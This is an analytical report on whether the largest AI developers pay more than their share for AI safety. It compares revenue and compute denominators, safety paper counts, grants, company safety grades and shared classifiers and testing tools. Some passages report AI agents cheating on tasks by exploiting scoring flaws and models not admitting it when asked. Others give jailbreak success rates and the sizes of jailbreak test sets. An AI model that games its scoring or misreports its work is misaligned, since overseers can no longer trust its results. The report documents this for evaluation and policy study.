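Profit is close to useless as a denominator for these companies. OpenAI made a net loss of $60.4 billion, and safety spending as a percentage of a loss is meaningless. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out in the first half of 2026. It still recorded a loss of about $80 billion, because the company's value had risen and it had to raise the recorded value of notes that investors could convert into shares. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so its revenue alone greatly understated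 what it could afford.

Research spending is a more promising denominator, since dividing safety spending by it gives the share of a company's research spending that goes to safety. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World, a trade magazine. But a fair comparison would require other developers to separate research from running costs in the same way.

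The choice matters even between two similar companies. The compute spending in the next table comes from Stanford HAI, which relies on Epoch AI's data.

| Measure of size | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic as % of OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $4.6 billion | 35% |
| Compute spending, 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion | 42% |
| Compute in use, December 2025 | 1.74 million chips | 1.19 million chips | 68% |

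If Anthropic spent half as much on safety as OpenAI, its safety spending would be higher than OpenAI's relative to revenue and compute spending, but lower relative to compute in use. Timing may explain part of the gap between the two compute measures, since Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic's compute spending rose towards the end of the year. Both companies are growing so fast that safety spending and the figure it is divided by need to cover the same months. According to the overview page *Leading AI companies*, Epoch AI's company database, last updated on November 23, 2026, is the most convenient place to find matching dates.

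### Data on states

GDP and population figures are official, regularly published and available for almost every country, which is probably one reason people fall back on them. Measures of AI activity are much patchier.

The AI Index, the standard source for investment, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States, $12.4 billion in China and $5.9 billion in Britain. Our World in Data, which republishes the series, notes that it focuses on external deals such as venture capital, so it largely misses what Google or Meta spend on AI out of their own profits. It also leaves out government money. That omission matters most for China, where state-backed funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

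AI investment is also volatile. In 2025 it grew by 160% in the United States and by 7% in Europe. A safety budget that stayed the same in dollars would have fallen as a share of AI investment by 62% in the United States and by about 7% in Europe. Anyone looking only at the ratios might think that the United States had sharply cut its safety spending.

Private investment may not be the right comparison for a government. By Stanford HAI's count, the United States awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. As a share of that average, the same institute budget would be nearly 170 times as large as it is as a share of private investment in 2025. Public spending is the more suitable comparison for a question about the government's priorities, while private investment is more suitable for one about the risk from the country's industry.

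Compute raises the same issue. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading company-owned systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for public ones, so governments own a shrinking share of their countries' computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies but doesn't track their location, and its estimates for China leave out smuggled chips. An American company's data centre in the Gulf could reasonably count towards either the United States or the host country.

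Training compute is also a poor basis for judging most states' shares. *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg's chart based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. Most other states have little or none, so even a small safety budget would make them appear to pay far more than their share. The measure is therefore useful mainly for comparing the United States with China.

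Data on benefit are the weakest. In the AI Index, one estimate puts generative AI use in the United States at 28.3% of the population, 24th in the world, and another puts it at 56% of adults. The different populations explain only part of the gap. The Index also reports a study that asked Americans how much money they would accept to give up generative AI for a month. Their answers implied that it was worth $172 billion a year to them, but this figure doesn't measure the value of making AI safe. Researchers could come closer to testing the hypothesis by asking people in several countries what they would pay to reduce a specific risk. However, people are not very good at putting a price on unlikely disasters.

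### How to run a fair test

Whether the largest developers pay more than their share depends on whether their safety spending is measured against their revenue or against the risk they create. Both measures are reasonable, and the largest developers could spend a larger fraction of their revenue on safety than smaller developers do but less relative to the risk they create.

The researcher should then choose the main denominator and put it on record before looking at any safety budgets, along with the members, the period and the rules for what counts as safety. Otherwise it is too easy to keep trying denominators until one works. Someone who tried ten unrelated denominators would have a 40% chance of finding at least one significant result where no real pattern existed. (Real denominators overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.)

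Researchers should also report results for several other denominators, including at least one each for ability to pay, contribution to risk, and benefit, and show how the results change without the largest member. Where the amounts are uncertain, they should give a range instead of a single figure. If the results agree across all the denominators, the choice between them matters little. If the results disagree, researchers should name the denominator every time, as in "A pays the most relative to GDP and the least relative to AI spending", and should not average the results into a single verdict. Even if all the results agree, the identification problem from the NATO studies would remain, since large members may have their own reasons to spend heavily.

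## How much safety research the largest AI companies produce

Published research is the easiest contribution to AI safety to count, because papers are public and list their authors' employers. But counting papers doesn't measure their cost, since a month's work on a small model and a year's work on a frontier model each count as one paper.

### Five companies and six universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The researchers used keywords and then a language model to class 1,178 of the papers as work on safety and reliability, which they defined broadly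 to include bias, privacy and policy as well as alignment.

Companies had 383 of the safety papers and universities had 795. After adjusting for shared authorship, safety made up about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. But the companies' work was much more influential, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each drew more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. If a new alignment method is close to a best-shot good, influence matters more than the number of papers, because most of the benefit would come from one widely adopted method.

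Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues also used fractional counting, which divides the credit for each paper among its authors' employers. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half the paper and half its citations. Without this adjustment, a company with one author out of forty would get as much credit as a company that wrote the whole paper. Fractional counting reduces the companies' total from 383 safety papers to 255 and the universities' from 795 to 438, which raises the companies' share of the combined total from 33% to 37%.

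The method weights every author equally, whether they led the project or ran one experiment. It also credits the authors' employers, although the exploitation hypothesis is about who pays. A company that funds a university laboratory therefore gets no credit for the laboratory's papers.

The citation totals also need some care. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to omit an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations, more than all of Anthropic's papers in the sample combined. That paper covers training models to follow instructions with human feedback, which helped make chatbots good enough to sell, so some of the most cited "safety" research is also some of the most profitable. Meta's total is probably also too low, because the researchers searched Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites for papers but not Meta's.

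The companies' choice of topics also suggests that private benefits influence their safety research. Over the whole sample, the universities published 2.3 times as many papers as the companies. The universities published 28 papers and the companies 24 on hallucinations, coding errors and other inaccuracies, which paying customers notice. The universities published 53 and the companies 8 on misinformation, spam and phishing, which mostly hurt people other than those customers. These are small numbers from a keyword search, but they fit the prediction that companies will favour safety work that improves their products.

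This sample can't test the exploitation hypothesis by itself, because it contains no small developers. Strauss and colleagues would have reported the same figures however much safety research small developers had published. Universities are not a substitute for small developers, since they don't sell AI models and they pay for research out of grants and fees.

Among the five companies in the sample, influence in safety research does not follow size. Google DeepMind published 969 papers on generative AI, after fractional counting, and Anthropic published 62, but Anthropic's safety work was cited more. Anthropic's papers on all subjects had 8,127 citations, so Google DeepMind's safety work must have had fewer than that, which is at most 12% of the company's 69,453 citations.

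### The newest count by company

An earlier study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, 2024), found 80 papers on technical work to develop AI safely that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. This is a narrower field than Strauss and colleagues studied. The companies had published nothing on two newer approaches that universities and civil society groups were exploring.

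The *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives a more recent count of safety papers from nine developers, including Meta, xAI, Mistral and three Chinese companies, but not Amazon or Microsoft. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index about twice a year. The count includes papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI, and excludes work on hallucinations. The table shows the count alongside Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power that five of these developers were using in December 2025.

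| Developer | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | Safety papers, 2025 | Chips in use (millions) | 2025 papers per million chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 46 | 20 | 1.19 | 16.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | 9 | 1.58 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 28 | 9 | 1.74 | 5.2 |
| Meta | 9 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 2 | – | – |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | – | – |
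| Mistral | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The three developers with the most computing power published 114 of the 127 papers, or 90%. Four of the other six developers published none. At first glance, this looks like what Olson and Zeckhauser would have predicted.

However, the list depends a good deal on judgement. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled most of it up to July 2025. The Future of Life Institute extended it and used its own research to add xAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies. The institute may have missed relevant work by companies whose publications it knows less well.

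### Does research rise with size?

The hypothesis predicts that the largest developers will have the heaviest burdens. Measured by papers per chip, Anthropic has the heaviest burden of the five companies with compute estimates, although it ranks third in computing power. The other four are close to the predicted order. The rank correlation between computing power and papers per chip is 0.6. With five companies, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance about one time in six. The estimates of computing power are also imprecise enough that the true order of the top three could be different.

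OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to compare because several measures of size are available for both. Anthropic was smaller on all of them in 2025, but it published more than twice as many safety papers.

| Safety papers in 2025 per | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion of revenue | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| $1 billion of compute spending | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| million chips in use | 5.2 | 16.8 |

The smaller company in this pair has a burden three to six times as heavy as the larger one's, whichever denominator is used.

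The choice between revenue and computing power as the basis for comparison matters a great deal for Google and Meta, which have far more revenue than OpenAI or Anthropic, most of it from advertising. Across these four companies, the rank correlation between revenue and safety papers per dollar of revenue is −0.8. By this measure, the companies best able to pay tend to contribute the least relative to their means. People who think rich companies should pay more will prefer to compare by revenue, while those who think advertising income has nothing to do with AI safety will prefer computing power.

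Meta fits the hypothesis worst on either measure. It is one of the richest companies in the world and used 84% as much computing power as Anthropic, yet it had one safety paper on the 2025 list, compared with Anthropic's 20. Alibaba, which also has far more revenue than Anthropic, had two.

Anthropic may value safety more than Meta does, since it has built its reputation on safety, and that would make it the "larger" member in Olson's sense. As with Greece and Turkey in NATO, though, this explanation needs evidence besides the contributions themselves.

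Publication habits are another possible explanation, because a company that publishes its safety research freely will seem to contribute more than one that does the same work in private.

### Do companies publish less when a rival publishes more?

Free-riding requires that some companies contribute less because others contribute more, so unequal burdens alone don't show it. The yearly counts offer a crude way to look for this effect.

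| Safety papers | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta together | 28 | 19 | 15 |

Anthropic published nine more papers in 2025 than in 2024, while the other three companies together published nine fewer, so the total stayed at 39. This matches the simplest version of the model, in which the other members together cut back by one unit for each extra unit one member contributes.

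Anthropic's output probably did not cause the earlier fall in the other three companies' output. If it had, their output should have stayed low while Anthropic kept up its pace. In the first five months of 2026, Anthropic published at roughly its 2025 rate, but the other three were publishing at a rate of 36 papers a year, well above their 2024 level. Competition and a shift towards products may also explain Google DeepMind's decline. Strauss and colleagues suggest that these caused the steep fall they found in its generative AI publications of every kind between 2023 and 2024.

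The four developers with no papers look more like free riders, but they may be contributing in other ways, such as by making other people's safety research possible. DeepSeek, for example, has released versions of its models from partway through training, which outside researchers find useful. Open-weight models also let researchers study the inside of a model without asking its developer's permission.

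### How much of the field this represents

Many more safety papers now come from outside this group of companies. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) counted the safety papers accepted at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, and found 34 in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. The conferences also grew, but safety's share of accepted papers still rose from 0.5% to 6.4%.

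The four counts differ mainly because they define safety differently and look in different places.

| Count | Whose papers | Period | Safety papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strauss and colleagues | Five companies | January 2020 to March 2025 | 383 |
| Delaney | Three companies | January 2022 to July 2024 | 80 |
| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies | January 2023 to May 2026 | 127 |
| Silva | Anyone accepted at ten conferences | 2020 to 2025 | 2,182 |

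The nine companies had 41 papers on the Future of Life Institute's list for 2025. Even if all 41 had appeared at these ten conferences, they would have made up only 3% of the 1,282 safety papers accepted that year. The real share of papers with a company author could be considerably higher, because the Institute's list is selective and Silva did not separate the papers by employer. Still, these figures give little support to the claim that a few companies produce most of the world's published safety research.

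Conference papers are an incomplete record, though. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted exclusively to AI safety, and that researchers often release their latest work as preprints or blog posts. To assemble their own collection of safety papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to add preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. A company that posts its findings on its own website might not appear in Silva's count.

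The companies may also matter more for some topics than for others. Nearly three quarters of the conference papers dealt with interpretability, with attacks that get a model to misbehave, or with alignment training. Only 28 of the 2,182 were about biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, deceptive models, or ways to keep an untrustworthy model under control. This is the kind of work for which access to the most capable models helps most, and it falls squarely within the scope of the Institute's list. If the largest developers do carry an outsized share of safety research, it is most likely to be in these areas. (Silva used a language model to classify papers from their titles and abstracts, so categories this small are only approximate.)

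### Money, staff and computing credits

The hypothesis is about how much companies pay, which their published papers don't show. Grants to outside researchers are useful evidence of payment, because it's clear where the money went and a company gets less back from a grant than from safety work on its own product.

OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute created to fund independent research. That is about 0.06% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The company has also budgeted $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health, and received more than 1,000 applications for the money.

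Google DeepMind has a safety research fund that gives out $5 million to $15 million a year, according to the Future of Life Institute, which took the figure from a third-party website. Relative to computing power, the two companies are fairly close. OpenAI's $7.5 million comes to about $4 per chip, and Google DeepMind's fund to between $3 and $9. But Google's parent company, Alphabet, has revenue of more than $300 billion a year, so even $15 million would be less than 0.005% of it. By revenue, then, OpenAI's burden is at least ten times as heavy. (This treats OpenAI's commitment as one year's giving. If the money is for several years, its burden is lighter.)

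Anthropic's support is harder to value in dollars. It pays for a four-month fellowship in which its staff supervise outside researchers, and it usually gives approved safety researchers $1,000 in credits to use its models. Anthropic would have to make 7,500 such awards to match OpenAI's $7.5 million at list price, and they would cost it less than that. The staff time could easily be worth more than the credits. OpenAI also offers credits of up to $1,000, and researchers from all three companies mentor in MATS, a training programme for people entering the field.

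The Institute identified no dedicated grant programme for outside safety research at Meta, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Here too, three leading developers differ from the rest, and Meta is in the same group as much smaller companies.

Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which runs an AI Safety Fund to support independent research, as Felstead notes. A pooled fund could provide better evidence than separate grant programmes, because a list of each member's contributions would show directly whether the largest paid more than in proportion to their size. The Forum's six members range from Anthropic to Amazon. The formula for contributions would also matter, since a fixed percentage for each member would resemble the arrangement for NATO's pipelines, while equal payments would weigh most heavily on the smallest members.

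The OpenAI Foundation has pledged far more than any of these sums. This non-profit, which controls OpenAI and owns about $130 billion of its shares, has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", which includes independent testing, industry standards and safety research. In March 2026 it committed to investing at least $1 billion of this within a year. If a tenth of that $1 billion went to AI resilience, it would be about 13 times OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project.

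It is debatable whether to count the OpenAI Foundation's spending as OpenAI's. The Foundation controls the company and its wealth comes from the company's success, so leaving its spending out would understate what OpenAI's owners contribute. But the spending doesn't come out of the company's revenue or slow down its products. OpenAI is roughly level with Google DeepMind without this money, and counting it would probably make OpenAI the largest funder in this group by a wide margin.

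The companies probably spend much more on safety internally than they give in grants. If 1% of Anthropic's research and development spending in the first half of 2026 went to safety, that would be $97 million.

The available sources on staffing mostly describe whether a safety team exists and how much authority it has. The Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Alibaba divides the work between the team behind its Qwen models and a company-wide security team. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) credited Meta with regularly publishing safety research, but found no evidence that it had empowered its trust and safety team. Because that assessment only recorded whether a company had met each commitment, Meta could meet the one on research while producing a small fraction of what Anthropic does.

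### Company safety ratings

The counts of papers and grants are a small part of the AI Safety Index, which mainly grades how companies behave. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release and how it protects whistleblowers. A score of 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F.

| Company | Score | Grade |
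| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The same three companies lead, but size does not predict the order of the rest well. Z.ai is much smaller than Alibaba but scored almost the same. The grades also follow a fixed standard that doesn't adjust for a company's resources, so a small developer could get an F while spending a larger share of its income on safety than Anthropic does.

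The grades are more useful for testing Olson and Zeckhauser's other prediction, that too little of a public good will be provided in total. In existential safety, the category that includes safety research and support for outside researchers, the best grade was a D+. The experts evidently think that even the largest contributors do far too little. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Counts of grants and papers would not show this.

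Some of the indicators reflect the Future of Life Institute's own priorities. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Other ratings can rank the companies differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed companies' written policies for handling dangerous capabilities, placed Meta second for risk analysis, 1% behind OpenAI. It praised Meta as the only company with both a clear commitment to halt development when controls were inadequate and a clear process for deciding when to do so. By mid-2026 Meta had replaced that commitment with a promise to continue development with mitigations.

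### Whether the models behave better

The effort a company puts into safety is also different from the result. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests of AI models. One test measures how often an AI agent cheats on an ordinary task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. The tracker gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

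Of 20 models, the seven that cheated least were all from OpenAI or Anthropic, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 50.9% and 62.8% of runs respectively.

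Google DeepMind has published the second-most safety papers in the Institute's count and belongs to one of the world's richest companies, so neither money nor research output guaranteed good behaviour. Nvidia, another very large company, also did badly. One of its open-weight models was among the worst for cheating, and another of its models was the easiest of 24 to break in a November 2026 contest to get past the models' safeguards. Attempts against it succeeded 11.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the most resistant model, from OpenAI.

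Company averages would hide a lot of this variation. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, while its newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, although the company had the same published research to draw on for all three.

The rates also depend on the tasks. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin 2026) reports that most of them did not acknowledge cheating when asked. A low score on Gray Swan's 25 scenarios is therefore good evidence about those scenarios but weaker evidence about a model's honesty in general. It is even weaker evidence of what the developer spent, since a company may have found a cheap fix for cheating or spent heavily on one that failed.

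## Safety tools that smaller and open-weight developers take from others

A developer that publishes no safety research can still use what others publish. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government all give away software for screening or testing AI models. If small developers rely on large ones for safety, it would most likely show in their use of these tools.

### Classifiers that screen prompts and answers

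A safety classifier is a model that judges whether a piece of content breaks a rule. Llama Guard 4, from Meta, takes a conversation and a list of forbidden categories. It returns either "safe" or "unsafe", and lists the codes of the categories that any unsafe content falls under. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives 14 default categories, from violent crimes to false information about voting, which developers can replace with their own.

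Google's ShieldGemma 2 takes an image and a written policy and returns the probability that the image violates the policy. The developer decides how high that probability must be before the product blocks the image. *Safer and Multimodal* (Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins, 2025) introduced it as a companion to the text classifiers Google had released the year before.

Traditional classifiers learn what counts as unsafe from thousands of labelled examples, so a company that changes its rules has to retrain them. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer instead supplies a policy in ordinary language each time, along with the content to check, and the model returns a decision with its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating. Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral, answers a single yes-or-no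 question about the content and returns a score. It runs on one graphics card with 16 GB of memory, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026).

| Tool | Maker | Current version | Licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | April 2025 | Llama 4 Community License |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Google | March 2025 | Google's own terms |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | October 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
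| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | August 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| Inspect (testing software) | Britain's AI Security Institute | 0.3.285 or later, November 2026 | MIT |
| Petri (testing software) | Anthropic, now Meridian Labs | 3.0, May 2026 | Open source |

The Apache and MIT licences let anyone use, modify and deploy a tool, which makes it close to a pure public good. Meta and Google attach conditions. Google, for instance, requires users to accept its terms before downloading ShieldGemma 2 and to follow a policy on prohibited uses afterwards (*ShieldGemma 2 model card*).

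OpenAI's free safety tool is slightly less accurate than its internal one. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the larger free model applied several policies at once without a mistake on 46.3% of test items, compared with 52.2% for the internal tool.

### One classifier in a small company's product

Suppose a small company runs a homework chatbot for teenagers on an open-weight model and adds Llama Guard 4. A student's message goes to Llama Guard first. If the result is "safe", the company's server passes the message to the chatbot. The server then sends Llama Guard the chatbot's answer together with the student's message, because an answer can look harmless out of context. If Llama Guard returns the code for self-harm, the server withholds the answer and shows a helpline number.

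The company did not have to define categories of harm, collect labelled examples or train a classifier. But it still has to decide how to respond to each code and whether the categories suit its product. One default category covers all specialised medical, legal and financial advice, which would get in the way of a health information service. The defaults also omit things a product might need to block, such as writing a student's essay for them.

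Running the classifier is fairly cheap. AI Viewer's *Meta* page, a third-party listing, lists hosted access at $0.18 per million tokens (word fragments) of input. At 100,000 exchanges a day, with two checks per exchange and 1,000 tokens per check, the classifier would cost $36 a day, or about $13,000 a year. Staff would cost more. If the classifier flags 1% of exchanges and someone spends a minute on each, the company needs nearly 17 hours of staff time every day. When a harmful answer gets through, the company also has to find the cause, fix it and deal with the people affected.

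A reasoning model would raise computing costs. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its launches. OpenAI limits the cost by using small classifiers to identify content that needs closer review.

Safety tools can take more work to use in languages other than English. Meta optimised Llama Guard 4 for English and leaves testing in other languages to developers. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a paper on a rival screening platform, scores classifiers out of 100 on how well they catch harmful content without flagging harmless content. When checking AI models' answers, Llama Guard 4 scores 66 in English but 50 in Japanese and 47 in Arabic. Its predecessor, Llama Guard 3, does better in every language listed. The mid-sized version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard scores between 76 and 80 in all of them. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Qwen3Guard*,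 the tool covers 119 languages. A company with Arabic-speaking customers could probably save a lot of work by choosing Alibaba's tool over Meta's.

### Testing software, test sets and published methods

Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI, released Inspect, a tool for testing AI models, in May 2024. Once the user picks a test and a model, Inspect sends the model the tasks, gives it any tools it needs inside a sealed-off environment, scores the results and keeps a detailed log. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made tests. Most need half a gigabyte of available memory, although some need up to 32, according to the notes for AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Users also get the maintenance free. The release history of AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists 20 new versions in August and September 2026.

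Anthropic released Petri, a tool for more open-ended tests, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in plain language, such as an AI assistant that comes across evidence of wrongdoing in company files. An "auditor" model simulates the company, the files and the users, and exchanges messages with the model under test, adjusting to what it does. A "judge" model then scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other faults. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released in January, added 70 scenarios. Mitchell's *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026) reports that in May Anthropic released version 3.0 and handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit.

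Serious testing is not cheap, even when the software is free. AISI points out that evaluators also need somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to manage their use of AI providers, and enough computing power to host models. Teams usually build all this from scratch, so AISI has published its own designs in an Engineering Playbook.

Test sets are easier to share, because most are lists of questions with a way to score the answers. HarmBench, for example, contains harmful requests that a safe model should refuse.

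Developers can also copy training methods and policies. OpenAI has described "deliberative alignment", in which a model learns the company's safety policies directly and reasons about what is safe. Mistral has explained that it trained Shieldstral partly on pairs of texts in which another model had rewritten harmless text to break one policy but not a very similar one. DeepSeek has published the full instruction its filter uses, which includes 11 safety standards. Other developers could adapt those standards as a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard.

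### What open-weight developers use and make

Download counts are a poor measure of how much developers rely on a safety tool, because a download might come from a student who never ran the model or from a company that screens millions of messages with it. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* had 5,595 downloads in a month in mid-2026, and ShieldGemma 2 had 3,346 in a month that spring.

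In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek compared its model with rivals on six public test sets, one of them from Anthropic. It took the scores for four of the six from HELM, an independent testing platform, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge answers. But DeepSeek also wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, expanded them into a set of 9,330 in 50 languages, and assembled 2,232 jailbreak templates (instructions meant to get round a model's safeguards). Its filter combines a keyword list with a review by its own DeepSeek-V3 model, although free classifiers already existed.

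DeepSeek has since disclosed less about its safety work. The table of contents of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists no section on safety, though the company may have run safety tests without publishing them.

Smaller developers also combine borrowed material with their own. *K2-V2* (2025) describes tests of the open model K2-V2 on 14,700 samples from 72 datasets. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 224 attack prompts that the Korean model's developer wrote in Korean, most of them conversations that build up to a harmful request over several messages. The developer then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge the answers, which is not free riding if it paid OpenAI for the service.

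Alibaba and Mistral give away safety tools as well as using those of others. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard scored highest on 8 of 14 public English tests, according to the company's own *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Mistral trained Shieldstral partly on public safety datasets, then released it for anyone to use. A count of safety papers, like the Future of Life Institute's, therefore understates what Alibaba, Mistral and Meta contribute.

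### Tests that outsiders pay for

Outsiders often test open-weight models at their own expense. Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the University of Pennsylvania and a division of Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts from HarmBench on it, and the model blocked none of them. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) describes that test and one by the security company Enkrypt AI that also found severe weaknesses. In March, *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) added 3,100 test cases based on a Chinese standard for generative AI services. DeepSeek's comparison uses scores from April 2025, so the outsiders published first.

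Competitors have tested models from Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), two other Chinese developers. In Petri's first trial, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 scenarios, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 was among the four worst for misaligned behaviour overall. The developer of A.X K2 tested attacks on Z.ai's GLM-5.1, which succeeded 66% of the time with step-by-step reasoning switched off and 41% with it on. Both testers were comparing rivals with their own models, so they had a commercial reason to pay for the tests.

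AISI, which has no model to sell, has used British public money to test Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro for hacking ability, and planned to do the same with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Z.ai and DeepSeek get a free expert assessment, but this saves them money only if they would otherwise have done similar tests themselves.

### When reliance counts as free-riding

Using a free safety tool can also be free-riding only if the developer spends less on safety than it would have without the tool. Suppose a small developer uses a free classifier and spends $50,000 a year on safety. If it would otherwise have spent $200,000, most of it on building a classifier, the free tool has reduced its spending by $150,000. If it would otherwise have skipped screening and spent $20,000, the free tool has increased its spending by $30,000. An outsider who saw only the $50,000 could not tell which case applied.

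Even in the first case, the public may lose little. A private classifier would have protected mainly the small developer's own users, who now have Llama Guard instead. Building one would also have duplicated work, which Felstead hopes sharing will prevent.

The maker of a safety tool pays little for each extra user. Meta, for example, pays almost nothing when another company downloads Llama Guard. Makers may also benefit from sharing their tools. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard as a preview partly to get feedback, and more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect. Makers can also influence standards, because a developer that keeps Llama Guard's default categories adopts Meta's view of what counts as harmful. Anthropic said it handed over Petri to keep it neutral, because people are more likely to trust a test that no AI company controls.

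Apollo Research, a small group that tests models for deception, is the clearest case of an organization replacing its own work with a free tool, though it is an evaluator rather than a developer. After a three-month trial, it dropped its own testing software for Inspect, which had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, the group accepted that it would have less control over design and that general-purpose software might suit its needs less well. Apollo now builds all its new tests on Inspect and planned to contribute to the software itself. The switch doesn't show that Apollo's total contribution to safety fell, because it could put the effort it saved into other work.

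The evidence that developers free-ride is weak. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral all built their own filters when they could have used someone else's. DeepSeek appears to have said nothing about safety in 2026, which could reflect free-riding or a loss of interest in publishing.

Better evidence would come from comparing developers' safety spending before and after the release of a good free classifier. Llama Guard 4 works much better in English than in Arabic, so developers of Arabic products could serve as a comparison group. If developers of English products cut their safety staff after its release, rather than moving them to other safety work, and developers of Arabic products made no such cuts, that would point to free-riding. A change of licence could provide a similar test by showing whether users who lost access built a replacement or went without.

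### Protection that the user can switch off

A borrowed safety classifier is a separate program from the model it protects, so whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to install one. Training a model to refuse harmful requests builds some protection into the model itself, but people with access to its parameters can often undo that training.

DeepSeek's tests of R1 show how much the share of unsafe answers can depend on the filter. The table gives that share for plain questions, then for questions combined with a jailbreak.

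| Model | Plain questions | With a jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

Users of DeepSeek's own service get the filtered version. Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model alone, and DeepSeek can only recommend that they add a similar filter. (The filter is also blunt. With it on, 87.3% of the jailbreak questions ended in a refusal.)

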